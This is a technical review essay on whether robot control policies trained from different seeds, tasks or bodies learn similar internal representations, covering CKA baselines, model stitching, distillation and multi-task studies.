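High weight CKA does not guarantee that two networks' activity is aligned, because it treats all 58 inputs equally, whereas the joints of a walking robot move together in a few repeating combinations. Two networks could weight most of the inputs similarly but respond differently to the combinations that occur during a walk, which would lower the alignment of their activity while their weight CKA stayed high. The comparison also leaves out the nonlinear step and the second hidden layer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis mainly covers the first layer of policies for one robot.

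The baseline of about 0.5 for random matrices may also be too low for the comparison between motions. The width formula for unrelated random layers, d/(n + d), applies here if the sensor inputs take the place of the n test inputs. With 58 inputs and 128 units it gives

128 / (58 + 128) ≈ 0.69,

which equals the lowest score between motions. By this estimate, the least similar motions are no more alike than chance, while policies for the same motion are still well above it.

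Even the high scores between seeds might add little to the finding about waists and hips. Suppose two networks give large weights to the same ten inputs and almost no weight to the other 48, but the large weights are otherwise random and independent. The effective number of inputs is then ten, so the expected CKA is about 128/(10 + 128), or 0.93. Real policies probably spread their weights more widely, but a shared emphasis on certain joints can still account for much of a high score without any agreement on how to combine them. One could test this by shuffling each input's weights separately among the hidden units. That would preserve the importance of every joint but destroy the relations between joints, so any fall in CKA would show how much those relations contribute.

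### Copies trained by imitation

To test whether the joint profile depends on learning by trial and error, Cheng and colleagues also distilled 50 policies per motion, training a new network to reproduce the outputs of each one. They recorded between 0.9 and 1.02 million observations and actions from each policy and trained the copy to predict the actions, without any reward or further contact with the simulator.

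The copies performed almost as well as the originals. On the kick, the hardest of the three motions to copy, they succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the originals. The average joint profiles of the copies and originals nearly coincided for every motion. Yet the weights were clearly different solutions. The originals tended to have larger weights, and networks made by blending an original with its copy could not perform the motion.

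Each copy started from the same random initial weights as its original, so the pairs were not independent. The shared start probably doesn't explain the average profile, because random initial weights are about equally large for every joint. It could explain some of the detailed resemblance between the two weight maps.

The shared behaviour is a bigger problem, because a network that reproduces another's motor commands has to respond to each joint in roughly the same way, at least in the recorded states. It is therefore unsurprising that its first layer reads the same joints. The experiment shows that a network can acquire the profile without a reward once the behaviour is fixed, but not that an imitation policy with its own seed and teacher would acquire it.

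### The few comparisons of activity

Researchers have compared network activity directly in simpler systems such as CartPole, where a simulated cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. Chang, Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained 74,000 CartPole networks with 30 hidden units each in *Agent Embeddings* (2019) and fitted a generative model to their weights. From this model they drew ten good networks, which kept the pole up for about 191 of 200 steps, and ten bad ones, which lasted about 29. They gave the networks 10,000 states and measured how well the hidden units of each pair of networks correlated.

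They concluded that good networks learn similar representations but make different decisions, and that the reverse is true of bad networks, which make the same bad decisions. If this held for robots, competent policies would learn similar representations even when they behaved differently.

The result for representations is weak, though. The average distance between hidden layers was 2.75 for good networks and 3.13 for bad ones, with standard deviations of 1.96 and 1.7. The distance measure is also questionable. It pairs the units of two networks in two ways, first using each unit only once and then allowing repeats, and the distance is the difference in total correlation between the two pairings. If every unit in one network had a correlation of 0.1 with every unit in the other, the totals would be equal and the distance would be zero, even though the networks had almost nothing in common.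 Because all 20 networks came from generative models, some of their resemblance may also come from those models.

Studies of robot arms offer more support for convergence. *Policy Stitching* (Jian, Lee and colleagues, 2023) splits each policy into a task module, which reads information such as the goal's position, and a robot module, which reads the joint angles and produces the commands. The task module passes a vector of 128 numbers to the robot module. The team trained one arm to reach goals in four regions, using four seeds. The vectors differed between seeds, but a nearly isometric transformation, such as a rotation or reflection, related one set to another.

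Jian and colleagues describe these representations as misaligned because a robot module trained with one seed cannot use the vectors from a network trained with another. The representations would still be almost perfectly aligned by kernel measures, because they differ mainly by rotations and reflections, which do not affect the nearest-neighbour score or CKA.

In *Perception Stitching* (Jian, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the same group found that vectors from image encoders trained with different cameras were also related by an approximate isometry. Each policy had two cameras and learned a task such as stacking cubes or opening doors by imitating 200 demonstrations. The team trained every policy to a 100% success rate before swapping any parts. To compare encoders, they replayed the same movements in front of each encoder's camera, which gave them matching pairs of images.

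Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence in simulated driving. In *R3L*, they trained agents to drive around a track from images in which the grass was either green or red. The two encoders placed matching frames in separate regions of their vector spaces. But when the team described each frame by its similarity to a fixed set of reference frames, matching frames had similar descriptions. So did frames from different parts of the track that looked alike, such as two bends.

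These findings count against the premise of weak convergence but do not settle the question. The arm study presents the relation between seeds as a motivating example, with only four runs. A goal position is also such a simple input that an untrained task module might arrange goals in much the same way as a trained one. A fair test would need to repeat the measurement on untrained modules.

Li and colleagues ran a related check on networks that predict the results of actions. They measured alignment between different frozen image encoders, then between the predictors built on them after one and ten passes through the training data. Alignment usually fell from the encoders to the early predictors and often rose again by the tenth pass. The predictors did not generally become more like their own encoders over that period, so the later agreement was not just a return to similarities already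 present in the encoders. The same fall and recovery in robot policies would be good evidence that they had learned something in common.

Policies that can all walk may also differ in ways that a similarity score based only on level walking would miss. Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, studied recurrent controllers for legged robots, some robust and some fragile. The fragile controllers had more fixed points with unstable directions and balanced worse when told to stand still. They could keep walking even after the team reset their recurrent activity to zero, which suggests that they relied more on current sensor readings and less on memory.

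Nobody appears to have run the most direct test, which would train one walking policy from many seeds, give all the resulting networks the same states, and compare the activity in every hidden layer with that of untrained networks. Comparisons across bodies and architectures are even rarer. The three robots in *Policy Stitching* were a seven-joint arm and two versions of it, each with one joint locked. The claim that narrow policies converge weakly so far has little direct evidence, and the limited evidence from policies trained on the same task leans against it.

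### Walking without learned features

As with recurrent networks, agreement between seeds could come from the task itself or from the way policies are ordinarily trained. Simpler controllers help distinguish these explanations.

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained policies with no hidden layer, so each motor command was a weighted sum of the sensor readings. The training method made small random changes to the weights and moved them in the directions that increased the reward. These linear policies achieved high rewards on all six standard simulated locomotion tasks, including the humanoid task, where their average reward of over 11,500 was the highest then reported.

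The team repeated the training with 100 seeds per task. About 70% of the runs succeeded on each task except a two-legged walker, on which only 20% did. Across runs, the humanoid developed several distinct gaits, including hopping on one leg, walking backwards and moving with a swirling motion. These odd gaits appeared with seeds that trained slowly, so a stricter performance standard might exclude some of them.

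A linear policy is an extreme case for the platonic hypothesis. Its only representation is its input, which is the same for every seed, so any two linear policies are perfectly aligned no matter how differently they walk, and learning plays no part in that alignment. A policy whose small hidden layer mostly passes its input along would be nearly as aligned, for the same reason.

The tasks may also have been too forgiving to show much about real walking. Recht argued in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that success on these benchmarks seemed to depend more on exploiting the simulator's approximations than on learning reasonable ways to walk. Results from a physical robot are therefore more persuasive.

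In *RANDPOL*, Liu, Jain and Nguyen (2025) trained a policy for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. They froze the policy's nonlinear hidden layers at their random initial values and trained only the readout, the final layer that turns hidden activity into motor commands. They did the same with the critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training and is not used to control the robot afterwards.

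For comparison, they trained ordinary networks with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard trial-and-error method that Cheng and colleagues also used for the G1. The robot had to follow commands for forward speed and turning rate over flat, rough and sloping ground. The table gives averages over five runs of each method.

| | Frozen random features | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters adjusted in training | 5,225 | 377,241 |
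| Mean reward | 21.8 | 31.4 |
| Error in forward speed | 0.266 | 0.225 |
| Error in turning rate | 0.394 | 0.215 |

Ordinary training was clearly better than random features. Its mean reward was 44% higher, while the errors with random features were 18% larger for forward speed and 83% larger for turning. These figures may understate the gap, because the random-feature policy had about twice as much simulated experience over the same number of training iterations. It still worked on a physical Go2 without further training. It walked on grass and uneven stone, and the tests included kicks and a hit from a basketball.

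The hidden units in this policy are random and were not trained for walking, and a new seed would produce a different set. If such a policy can walk, the task does not require any particular set of learned features. This counts against the idea that a narrow control task determines a single hidden representation, at least at the level of performance that Liu and colleagues achieved. A higher performance standard could allow fewer representations. For example, a policy that had to turn as accurately as the ordinary networks might need features that random layers do not provide.

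Different random features can still produce similar kernels. The Go2 policy receives about 45 numbers and passes them to a random layer of 500 units. By the formula for untrained linear layers with independent inputs, two such layers would have a CKA of about 500/(500 + 45), or 0.92. Two of these policies might therefore look highly aligned even if neither had learned any features.

Comparing the random layers with the trained ones would be more useful. Since the trained networks perform better, their hidden layers have probably moved away from a random arrangement. If the kernels of the two types differ substantially, at least two different representations are good enough for walking. The trained networks might still closely resemble each other. In Qian and Pehlevan's experiments, ordinary training kept finding the same solution to tasks that had several, and the same could be true of walking.

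### The body or the training recipe

The G1 policies rely on the same joints either because they share a body or because they share an input format and a training recipe. If the shared body is the cause, the robot's mechanics make some signals more useful than others. The waist links the heavy torso to the legs, so any policy that keeps the robot upright has to use signals from it. If the shared format and recipe are the cause, the similarity comes from engineers' choices, such as how to represent the body in the network's input and how to translate its outputs into movement.

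Only agreement that comes from a shared body resembles the platonic hypothesis, because the body is part of the world that the policy has to deal with. Separate laboratories with the same robot would face the same mechanics, whereas agreement that comes from a shared training recipe could disappear if one laboratory changed its recipe.

Cheng and colleagues favour the first reading. Besides the imitation experiment, they compared policies trained with and without domain randomisation, which varies the simulated robot so that the policy can cope with a real one. They randomised the friction under the feet, the torso's centre of mass and joint sensor errors. When the policies started from the same initial weights, their overall weight patterns were similar after training, although many individual weights differed substantially.

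These experiments varied the training objective and the simulated conditions but kept most of the setup the same. Every policy had the same hidden layers, received joint positions and velocities in the same form, and controlled its joints by setting target angles relative to a default pose. For dancing and kicking, the entire input format was the same. The study therefore shows that the joint profile persists across some changes to the setup, but it does not show that the body causes the profile.

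The input format alone can organise a hidden layer. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) trained policies to pick up an object with a simulated robot arm. Some policies received raw camera images, and others received a short code from a separate network that had already learned to compress such images. In three-dimensional plots of hidden activity, trained policies of both kinds placed states with similar rewards close together. An untrained policy that received the codes did the same under four different methods of choosing random weights, but an untrained policy that received images did not.

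The G1's joint angles are also a compact, well-organised description of the robot, so two policies could have similar hidden activity for the same reason. This explains the emphasis on waists and hips less well, because random initial weights do not favour any joint and the pattern must therefore develop during training.

A study of a different robot adds a little evidence. In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied policies trained to make a simulated A1, a four-legged robot, trot, bound and recover from falls. They measured how strongly each of 64 inputs influenced the motor commands, tracing its effect through the whole network. In all three skills the most important inputs were joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the body's linear and angular velocity, which together made up about 80% of the total importance.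 The ranking held across repeated training runs, on rough ground and at different gait frequencies.

Joint positions and gravity stand out on both a humanoid and a four-legged robot, so that part of the G1 pattern cannot depend on having a humanoid body. It might reflect what any legged robot needs for balance, or the similar ways engineers represent legged robots in their networks' inputs.

The two studies' results differ at the level of single joints. When trotting, the A1 policies relied heavily on the rear hips, because the rear legs do more of the pushing. When bounding, they relied more on the front knees than the rear knees, because the front legs absorb the landing. The G1 profile hardly changed between walking, dancing and kicking. The results may differ because Yu and colleagues traced influence all the way to the output, while the G1 study traced it only to the first layer. Perhaps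 the first layer collects much the same signals for every motion, and later layers use them differently. In that case, measuring only the first layer would overstate how much policies for different motions have in common.

Yu and colleagues also retrained the A1 policies with only the most important inputs. These policies performed about as well as those given the full set, which included joint torques and foot contacts. A policy for this robot therefore doesn't have to represent everything the robot's sensors could measure. Several input formats are good enough, and policies trained on different formats may represent the same movement differently.

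Two experiments could separate the readings more cleanly. One would keep the G1's body and change the format, for example by replacing the 58 joint readings with 58 fixed mixtures of them, which loses no information if the mixing is invertible. Researchers could then compare the hidden activity of policies trained on the original and mixed inputs in the same physical states. If alignment between the two groups were as high as within each group, the format could not be the main cause of the agreement. A large drop would favour the recipe as the explanation.

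The other experiment would keep the same list of inputs and change the body. Domain randomisation moved the torso's centre of mass by at most five centimetres in any direction, which is probably too little to change which joints matter. Locking the waist or moving much of the torso's mass into the legs would alter the mechanics of balance more. If the policies still gave their largest weights to the waist when it could no longer move, the body would be very unlikely to explain those weights.

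## Tests that match behaviour or exchange parts between policies

Two walking policies can earn the same reward with different gaits, because a reward, unlike an image classifier's labels, does not specify the correct output. Their hidden layers may then differ only because the policies produce different motor commands. A low similarity score between them would be little evidence about whether networks that behave the same way have similar representations.

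Two policies with identical hidden layers could still behave differently if their final layers differed. But training usually shapes a hidden layer to suit the final layer, so different behaviour remains another possible explanation for any low similarity score. Researchers can address this by making policies behave alike before comparing them, or by testing directly whether one policy can use another's representation.

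### Measuring and reducing differences in behaviour

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how differently separate training runs behave. Their policies respond to each state with a bell-shaped distribution of motor commands, from which the robot draws one. For each pair of runs, the team calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are. They averaged it over both directions and over states that the policies from all the runs visited. For a single motor, if the distributions have means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is

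(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2σ²).

A divergence of 1 therefore means that the average commands are about 1.4 standard deviations apart.

The team trained policies from ten seeds on each of 18 simulated control tasks. Policies trained in the ordinary way earned high rewards but diverged very widely between runs. Of three policies for a simulated cheetah on a running task, one started with a small hop, another started by walking, and the third started with a medium hop followed by a larger jump.

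To reduce these differences, Hussing and colleagues developed QED, a method that makes a policy act more randomly in states where the best action is uncertain. In the idealised version, the policy chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/α), where Q(a) is the estimated future reward and the temperature α sets the amount of randomness. If two runs use the same temperature and their estimates never differ by more than D, the divergence between their policies is at most 2D/α. One run has no access to another's estimates, so QED instead uses the disagreement between two value networks trained within the same run. Across the 18 tasks, early disagreement between these networks predicted disagreement between seeds well (R² = 0.77).

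QED reduced the divergence by a factor of about 100 with both learning algorithms tested, and at well-chosen settings it did so without reducing reward. The strictest settings brought the divergence close to 1, but reward fell by about 5% with one algorithm and by more than 10% with the other.

The drop in divergence overstates the improvement, because QED adds randomness. Making σ ten times as large would cut the divergence by a factor of 100 even if the average commands stayed just as far apart. But Hussing and colleagues also measured the distance between different policies' actions over runs of 100 steps, and that fell substantially too. The cheetahs trained with QED all started with the same wide jump.

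Hussing and colleagues studied behaviour but did not compare hidden layers. A robotics team could train one group of walking policies normally and another with QED, then measure how closely the hidden layers align within each group. Higher alignment in the QED group would suggest that differences in gait had lowered alignment among the normally trained policies. It would not prove this, because QED also changes how a policy explores during training.

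### Success rates are a noisy guide to seed effects

On physical robots, the usual evidence that two training runs differ is a difference in success rates. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured how weak that evidence is. He trained four kinds of policy to control an SO-101, a low-cost robot arm, by imitating a human operator who picked up a green ball and dropped it into a basket, ignoring two red ones. Each standard test consisted of one attempt at each of ten fixed arrangements of the balls.

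In twelve cases Cowling tested the same network twice. The two scores differed by 2 successes out of 10 on average, and the outcome changed on 40 of the 120 arrangements. If the attempts had been independent, about 44 would have changed. Two networks therefore have to differ by about 6 successes out of 10, such as 2 against 8, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. By a standard calculation, an experimenter needs about 90 attempts per network to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 70% one.

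Some of the apparent seed effects in the study are no larger than this noise. Cowling trained ACT, a policy that learns from scratch and plans 100 actions at a time, with four seeds on each of five amounts of data. One seed succeeded in 19 of 50 attempts overall, while the others succeeded in 27 or 28. But he singled out that seed after seeing the results, and he does not claim it was really worse.

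Diffusion Policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from random ones, varied more. After training on 100 demonstrations, one seed scored 6 out of 10 and the other scored 0 in both its tests. With 200 demonstrations, the first seed scored 3 and the second scored 7, but the second scored only 2 when Cowling retested it six days later.

Even a real difference in success can come from a small part of the behaviour. Four seeds of SmolVLA, a compact vision-language-action model, each trained on 200 demonstrations, succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 out of 10 attempts. The arm failed to start moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of those attempts, respectively, and the seeds did about equally well once it started. Across all the working policies, the accuracy of the first grasp differed detectably between seeds in only one of 20 comparisons.

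Success rates can make similar policies look different, and the cheetahs show that policies with good rewards can behave very differently. A study of representations should therefore match policies on their actions rather than their scores.

### Joining the front of one network to the back of another

Model stitching tests compatibility without a similarity score. Researchers cut two trained networks at a chosen layer and connect the front of network A to the back of network B through an adapter T:

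hybrid(x) = back_B( T( front_A(x) ) ).

Both halves stay frozen, and T is usually an affine map fitted to a set of inputs. If the hybrid does the task about as well as B, A's representation contains the information that the back half of B needs, in a form that T can translate.

A successful stitch is weaker evidence that two networks have similar representations when T is more flexible, because a deep network used as T could do much of the task itself. Even stitching with an affine map is a more permissive test than CKA, because the map can undo a stretch that lowers the CKA score. Two networks can therefore stitch well despite a low CKA. However, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error after stitching in terms of kernel alignment, which gives a reason to expect well-aligned networks to stitch well.

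How researchers fit T also matters. They can train it so that the hybrid gives correct answers, or so that the hybrid reproduces network A's outputs, as in *Model Alignment Search* (2025). They can also fit T so that its output matches B's own activity at the cut. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) argues that training for correct answers can make the test too easy to pass, because T can exploit quirks in B's later layers. Matching activity can make the test too hard to pass, because it counts differences that don't affect the output of those layers.

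Stitching has another problem: it can succeed between networks that rely on different evidence. Athanasiadis and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Smith and colleagues in which image classifiers trained to use different visual cues were still compatible. Something similar could happen with robots if, for example, policy A tracked the robot's stride from its hips and policy B tracked it from its knees. The hips and knees move together in a normal walk, so a simple map could translate between the two policies and the hybrid would walk well. But A and B would respond differently if a knee jammed.

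To detect such cases, Athanasiadis and colleagues start from random noise and construct artificial images that the front of A represents almost exactly as it does real ones. They fit T on the artificial images, using B's responses as the target, and test the hybrid on real images. If B responds to something that A ignores, its responses to an artificial image and to the real one will differ, and the fit will be worse. By this stricter test, ordinary classifiers and classifiers trained to resist deliberately misleading images were less similar than earlier stitching studies had suggested. A robotics team could apply the same test with artificial joint readings.

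### Stitched robot arms

Robotics researchers stitch policies together mainly to reuse them, but the results are also evidence about representations. Jian and colleagues combined the task module of one robot-arm policy with the robot module of another. Since the vectors from different seeds differed roughly by a rotation or reflection, the team replaced each vector with a relative representation, which lists its cosine similarities to the vectors of 128 fixed reference states, or anchors. Rotating all the vectors together leaves these similarities unchanged.

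The alignment step adds no trainable parameters, but both policies use it throughout training. The experiment therefore shows that policies can learn to be compatible when their design encourages it. Compatibility between ordinary policies would be stronger evidence of convergence.

In a test on a real UR5 arm, one policy learned to push a cube with a joint locked, and another learned to push a cylinder with every joint free. The team then joined the cube policy's task module to the cylinder policy's robot module. With relative representations, this hybrid pushed the cube to its goal in 40% of 20 trials on the arm with all joints free. Without them, it touched the cube in 75% of trials but never pushed it to the goal.

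The simulated results are weaker. On three combinations close to the training conditions, hybrids succeeded in 27%, 24% and 17% of trials with alignment and in 14%, 7% and 7% without it. On five harder combinations, success rates ranged from 2% to 15%, and alignment lowered them in three cases.

Even these figures overstate how well the hybrids worked. Jian and colleagues also cut conventional networks in half and stitched them without any alignment. In four of the eight combinations, these unaligned hybrids never touched the object, yet they still "succeeded" in 3% to 8% of trials, presumably because the object sometimes started close enough to its goal. Most of the harder combinations did little or no better than that baseline. The failures are also hard to interpret, because each hybrid had to handle a pairing of arm and task that neither policy had trained on.

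### Stitched drivers and game players

The simulated driving experiments in *R3L* allow a cleaner comparison, because some of the hybrids combine agents that differ only in their random seeds. Ricciardi and colleagues split each agent after its encoder, the layers that process the image, and attached the encoder to another agent's controller. Like the robot-arm team, they trained the agents on relative representations from the start.

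Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) dropped that requirement in a follow-up, *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*. They trained ordinary agents, then used pairs of matching frames to fit an affine or orthogonal map (one that can only rotate or reflect) from one encoder's vectors to another's. They left the encoders and controllers unchanged. The table gives average scores for hybrids made from agents trained under the same conditions with different seeds.

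| Game | Alignment step | Hybrid without alignment | Hybrid with alignment | Intact agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, green grass | Relative representations, used in training | 175 | 781 | 832 |
| CarRacing, green grass | Map fitted after training | 175 | 822 | 829 |
| Pong, plain background | Relative representations, used in training | −21 | 0 | 21 |
| LunarLander, white background | Map fitted after training | −413 | 19 | 221 |

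The CarRacing result with a fitted map is the best evidence here that ordinary, separately trained agents learn compatible representations of a narrow task. The same encoders and controllers scored 175 when joined directly and 822 with a map between them, so failure without a map is weak evidence that representations are incompatible. Encoders trained on red or blue grass worked just as well with controllers trained on green grass, scoring 859 and 839.

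This compatibility is limited to information that a simple map can translate. The map can mix every unit of one encoder into every unit of the other, so the two may share no individual features. They may also have extracted the same information in different ways. An untrained encoder would be a useful baseline. If a controller could drive nearly as well on that encoder's random image features, passed through a fitted map, the result would be due more to the images and the map than to anything the encoders had learned.

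Results from LunarLander, a game in which the agent must land a spacecraft on a platform, show that representations can look very similar without being interchangeable. In both games, the map raised the average cosine similarity between matching frames from 0.23–0.30 to 0.92–0.99, but the stitched LunarLander agents still scored far below intact ones. The team suggests that a slight mismatch is enough to send the lander off course and make it crash.

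Small errors also matter more in Pong than in driving, where a car can correct a bad turn a moment later. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and the aligned hybrids averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 20, so some must have won almost every point while others lost almost every point. A hybrid's score therefore depends on how well the task tolerates errors as well as on how well the representations match, and good driving may need only coarse agreement. Walking probably tolerates errors less well than driving, because a robot can't recover from a fall as easily as a car can correct a turn.

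### One teacher, many students

None of these experiments compares the hidden layers of separately initialised policies that behave identically. A team could produce such policies by distillation, training many students from different random initial weights to copy the recorded commands of one walking policy, the teacher. The humanoid distillation experiment by Cheng and colleagues did not produce them, because each student started from its own teacher's initial weights.

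The students would have to match the teacher closely in more than the recorded states, because small errors can carry a student into states the teacher never visited. The team should therefore also compare commands in the states the students reach.

Students that issue the same commands could still differ widely in their hidden layers. The G1 walking policy computes its 29 commands as weighted sums of the activity of 128 hidden units, plus constants. Students with the same commands must match on those 29 combinations of activity, but can differ in up to 99 other dimensions. High alignment between students would therefore be informative, because copying the same teacher does not guarantee it.

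Using several teachers would separate the effect of behaviour from the effect of distillation. With five teachers that walk differently and ten students for each, 225 pairs of students would share a teacher and 1,000 pairs would not. All 50 students would learn by the same method, so the method could not explain a difference between the two groups of pairs. The team would also need to measure untrained networks on the same states.

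Suppose pairs of untrained networks scored 0.4. If pairs of students scored 0.9 when they shared a teacher and 0.6 when they had different teachers, much of the weak alignment between ordinary walking policies could come from their different gaits. If both scores were 0.6, gait would matter little, and networks would represent the same behaviour in substantially different ways. That would be much stronger evidence against unconditional universality than a low score between two policies that walk differently. If both scores were 0.9, narrow policies would not be weakly aligned, at least when they learn by imitation.

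The same design could test task breadth. One group of students would copy a teacher that only walks, and another group, with students of the same size and architecture, would copy a teacher that walks, dances and kicks. Students within each group would behave alike. If the second group's representations were more aligned when both groups received the same walking states, more consistent behaviour could not explain the difference.

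## Small controllers trained on many tasks or many bodies

Driscoll and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on many tasks, but the networks had no body to control. Small robot policies trained on many tasks or bodies could isolate the effect of breadth. Agents that act in a simulated world, and controllers that run many robots or many motions, are closer to such policies than those networks were. Most studies of these agents and controllers report how well they work, and few examine what their hidden layers represent.

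### 108 instructions in a grid world

In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) trained a small agent in BabyAI, a simulated grid world with coloured balls, boxes and keys. The agent saw the nearby part of the grid and received a written instruction, such as "go to the red ball". At each step it picked one of six actions, such as turning left or picking something up. It learned by imitating 10,000 demonstrations from a program that can carry out every instruction. After training, it succeeded up to 95% of the time when told to move away from an object, and 85% when told to approach one or pick one up.

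One part of the network turns the instruction into a vector of 128 numbers, its embedding, and a later part combines it with the image. The network had no language pretraining, so it learned its embeddings only from imitating the demonstrations. Milano and Nolfi trained ten agents from different seeds and compared their embeddings of all 108 instructions with those of six pretrained models. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek were trained to predict the next word of a text, BERT to fill in missing words, and CLIP and BLIP on images with captions.

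The paper's measure, precision at k, is the same as the mutual nearest-neighbour score. The abstract gives scores of 0.70 to 0.73 at k = 15 for BLIP and the three next-word predictors, but the averages in the detailed results are 0.66 to 0.70. CLIP scored 0.31 and BERT 0.35. The next-word predictors scored 0.83 to 0.93 with each other. Each instruction has 107 possible neighbours, so two unrelated networks would score 15/107, or 0.14, by chance.

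An agent that learned only to move around a grid therefore groups instructions much as a large language model does. However, the instructions all follow one template, which combines one of six verb phrases with one of six colours and one of three objects. This makes the result weaker evidence for the platonic hypothesis than it would be if the instructions were varied.

Suppose an agent and a language model are similar only in that both group instructions by verb phrase, and they order the instructions within each group in unrelated ways. Each instruction shares its verb phrase with 17 others, so the two networks would have k/17 of their neighbours in common on average.

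| k | Chance | Expected from shared verb grouping alone | Measured with Llama | Measured with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.31 |

The scores with Llama are below the verb-grouping figures at every k. Grouping by colour alone would give the same figures as grouping by verb, because each colour also appears in 18 instructions. The networks may agree on more than verb or colour, but agreement on either one would be enough to explain the scores. The scores with CLIP are no better than chance at k = 1 and hardly better at k = 5.

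Milano and Nolfi shuffled the sentences 1,000 times and found that all the pretrained models scored above chance at k = 15. But shuffling also breaks up the template, so it can't separate learned agreement from agreement due to wording. A better baseline would be an untrained copy of the instruction encoder with a random vector for each word, which would probably also place sentences with shared words close together. Synonyms would be a sharper test. "Avoid" and "stay away" call for the same behaviour but share no words, so an agent that organises instructions by action should place them close together. The agents obeyed synonyms equally well, but Milano and Nolfi do not report whether the synonyms' embeddings were close.

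The low score for BERT may be partly due to how the team read out its embeddings. They averaged the vectors of all the words for the next-word predictors, which gives sentences that share words similar embeddings. For BERT, they used the vector of a marker at the start of the sentence. BLIP also produces one vector per sentence and still scored highly, so the readout can't explain all the differences between models.

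In a second test, the team rotated the agents' embeddings to fit those of each pretrained model. The remaining mismatch was 0.75 to 0.80 for the next-word predictors and above 0.85 for BLIP, on a scale where random embeddings score about 1. The overall layouts therefore agreed much less than the lists of neighbours.

Even a perfect match would provide little evidence about motor control, because the instruction embedding represents a command. The network computes it before processing the image, and it stays the same as the agent moves. Its closest counterpart in the G1 walking policy is the commanded velocity. Two layers of the image network were pretrained on photographs, but this is a smaller concern because they could influence the instruction embedding only through the training signal.

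The study also can't show what task breadth contributed. Its 108 instructions amount to three behaviours aimed at 18 targets, and it reports no agents trained on a single behaviour for comparison. It doesn't report how well the ten agents agreed with each other, either.

### From one task to three in a fixed network

Park made the comparison that the grid-world study lacks, although his networks answer geometry questions instead of controlling anything. The questions are about 5,075 real cities, each identified by an arbitrary number. He trained the networks on the questions and correct answers, without giving them the cities' coordinates. The seven tasks include giving the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, and the compass direction from one to another.

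Park trained transformers of the same size, with six layers of width 128, on one, two or three tasks, using three seeds for each combination, and measured CKA between their representations of the cities. Average scores between networks trained on different single tasks were as low as 0.48. For the two-task networks in his main comparison, the averages between different task combinations all exceeded 0.84. When he compared only networks with no task in common, the average in the later layers levelled off at about 0.85 for two and three tasks. Networks trained on the same tasks from different seeds also became more alike as tasks were added, with average scores of at least 0.89 for two tasks.

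Several common distortions don't explain this result. All but one of the single-task networks also performed well, so the increase doesn't reflect a difference in competence. The layers were equally wide, and with about 4,500 test cities, width alone would produce a CKA of only about 0.05. The single-task network that performed poorly had to decide whether two lines cross, which it failed to learn without a second task. Its CKA with the successful networks was close to zero, so the arbitrary city numbers given to all the networks can't account for the agreement among the others.

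The amount of distinct data is harder to rule out as an explanation. Park generated a million examples per task and trained every network on 42 million examples, counting repeats. A single-task network saw each example 42 times, while a three-task network saw each of its three million examples 14 times. More varied examples might have increased alignment even if they had all come from one task. Training a single-task network on three million different examples would settle this.

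Alignment stopped rising at two tasks in most layers. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024), a theoretical study, argues that networks converge when their tasks together cover all the underlying variables of the data. Park's world has only two, a city's horizontal and vertical position, so two tasks may be enough. A humanoid robot has dozens, and training it on more walking speeds would leave most possible arm movements uncovered.

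Representations that agree after training on several tasks may not agree after further training. Park took a network trained on all seven tasks and trained it further on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. When this training included the distance task, the network tended to place the new cities off its existing map, and the error in reading out their positions was nearly ten times as large. A robot policy retrained for a new motion could similarly drift from a shared representation.

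### One network for many bodies

An ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so it can't control robots with different numbers of joints. Bohlinger, Czechmanowski and colleagues (2024), in *One Policy to Run Them All*, solved this with a design called URMA, which handles one joint at a time. For each joint j, the network receives the current readings oⱼ, such as the joint's angle and velocity, and a description dⱼ, which includes its position on the body, its axis of rotation and the strength of its motor. One small subnetwork turns the description into a list of weights w(dⱼ), and another turns the readings into a vector g(oⱼ) of the same length. URMA multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results for all the joints:

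z = Σⱼ w(dⱼ) g(oⱼ).

The vector z has the same length for a robot with eight joints as for one with 24. The weights for each joint add up to 1, and training can concentrate them on a few entries, so that information about a knee and a hip ends up in different parts of z. Readings from foot sensors go through the same procedure. A core network then combines these results with readings for the whole body, such as the direction of gravity, into a second vector. A decoder combines this vector with each joint's description and readings to produce a command for that joint.

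The team trained one URMA policy to make 16 simulated robots walk, including nine four-legged robots and five humanoids. The policy has about 430,000 parameters, 13 times as many as the G1 walking policy but far fewer than a language model.

To test how the policy uses the descriptions, Bohlinger and colleagues shuffled them among the joints after training. A four-legged A1 could still stand but fell within a step or two when commanded to move, and a humanoid H1 fell almost at once. When they tripled the strength of the motor controllers in the A1's description, the policy issued smaller commands. The policy has evidently learned how a body's properties should affect its movements. These tests don't show whether a second URMA policy would represent those properties in the same way. The team trained every design from five seeds but compared only the rewards.

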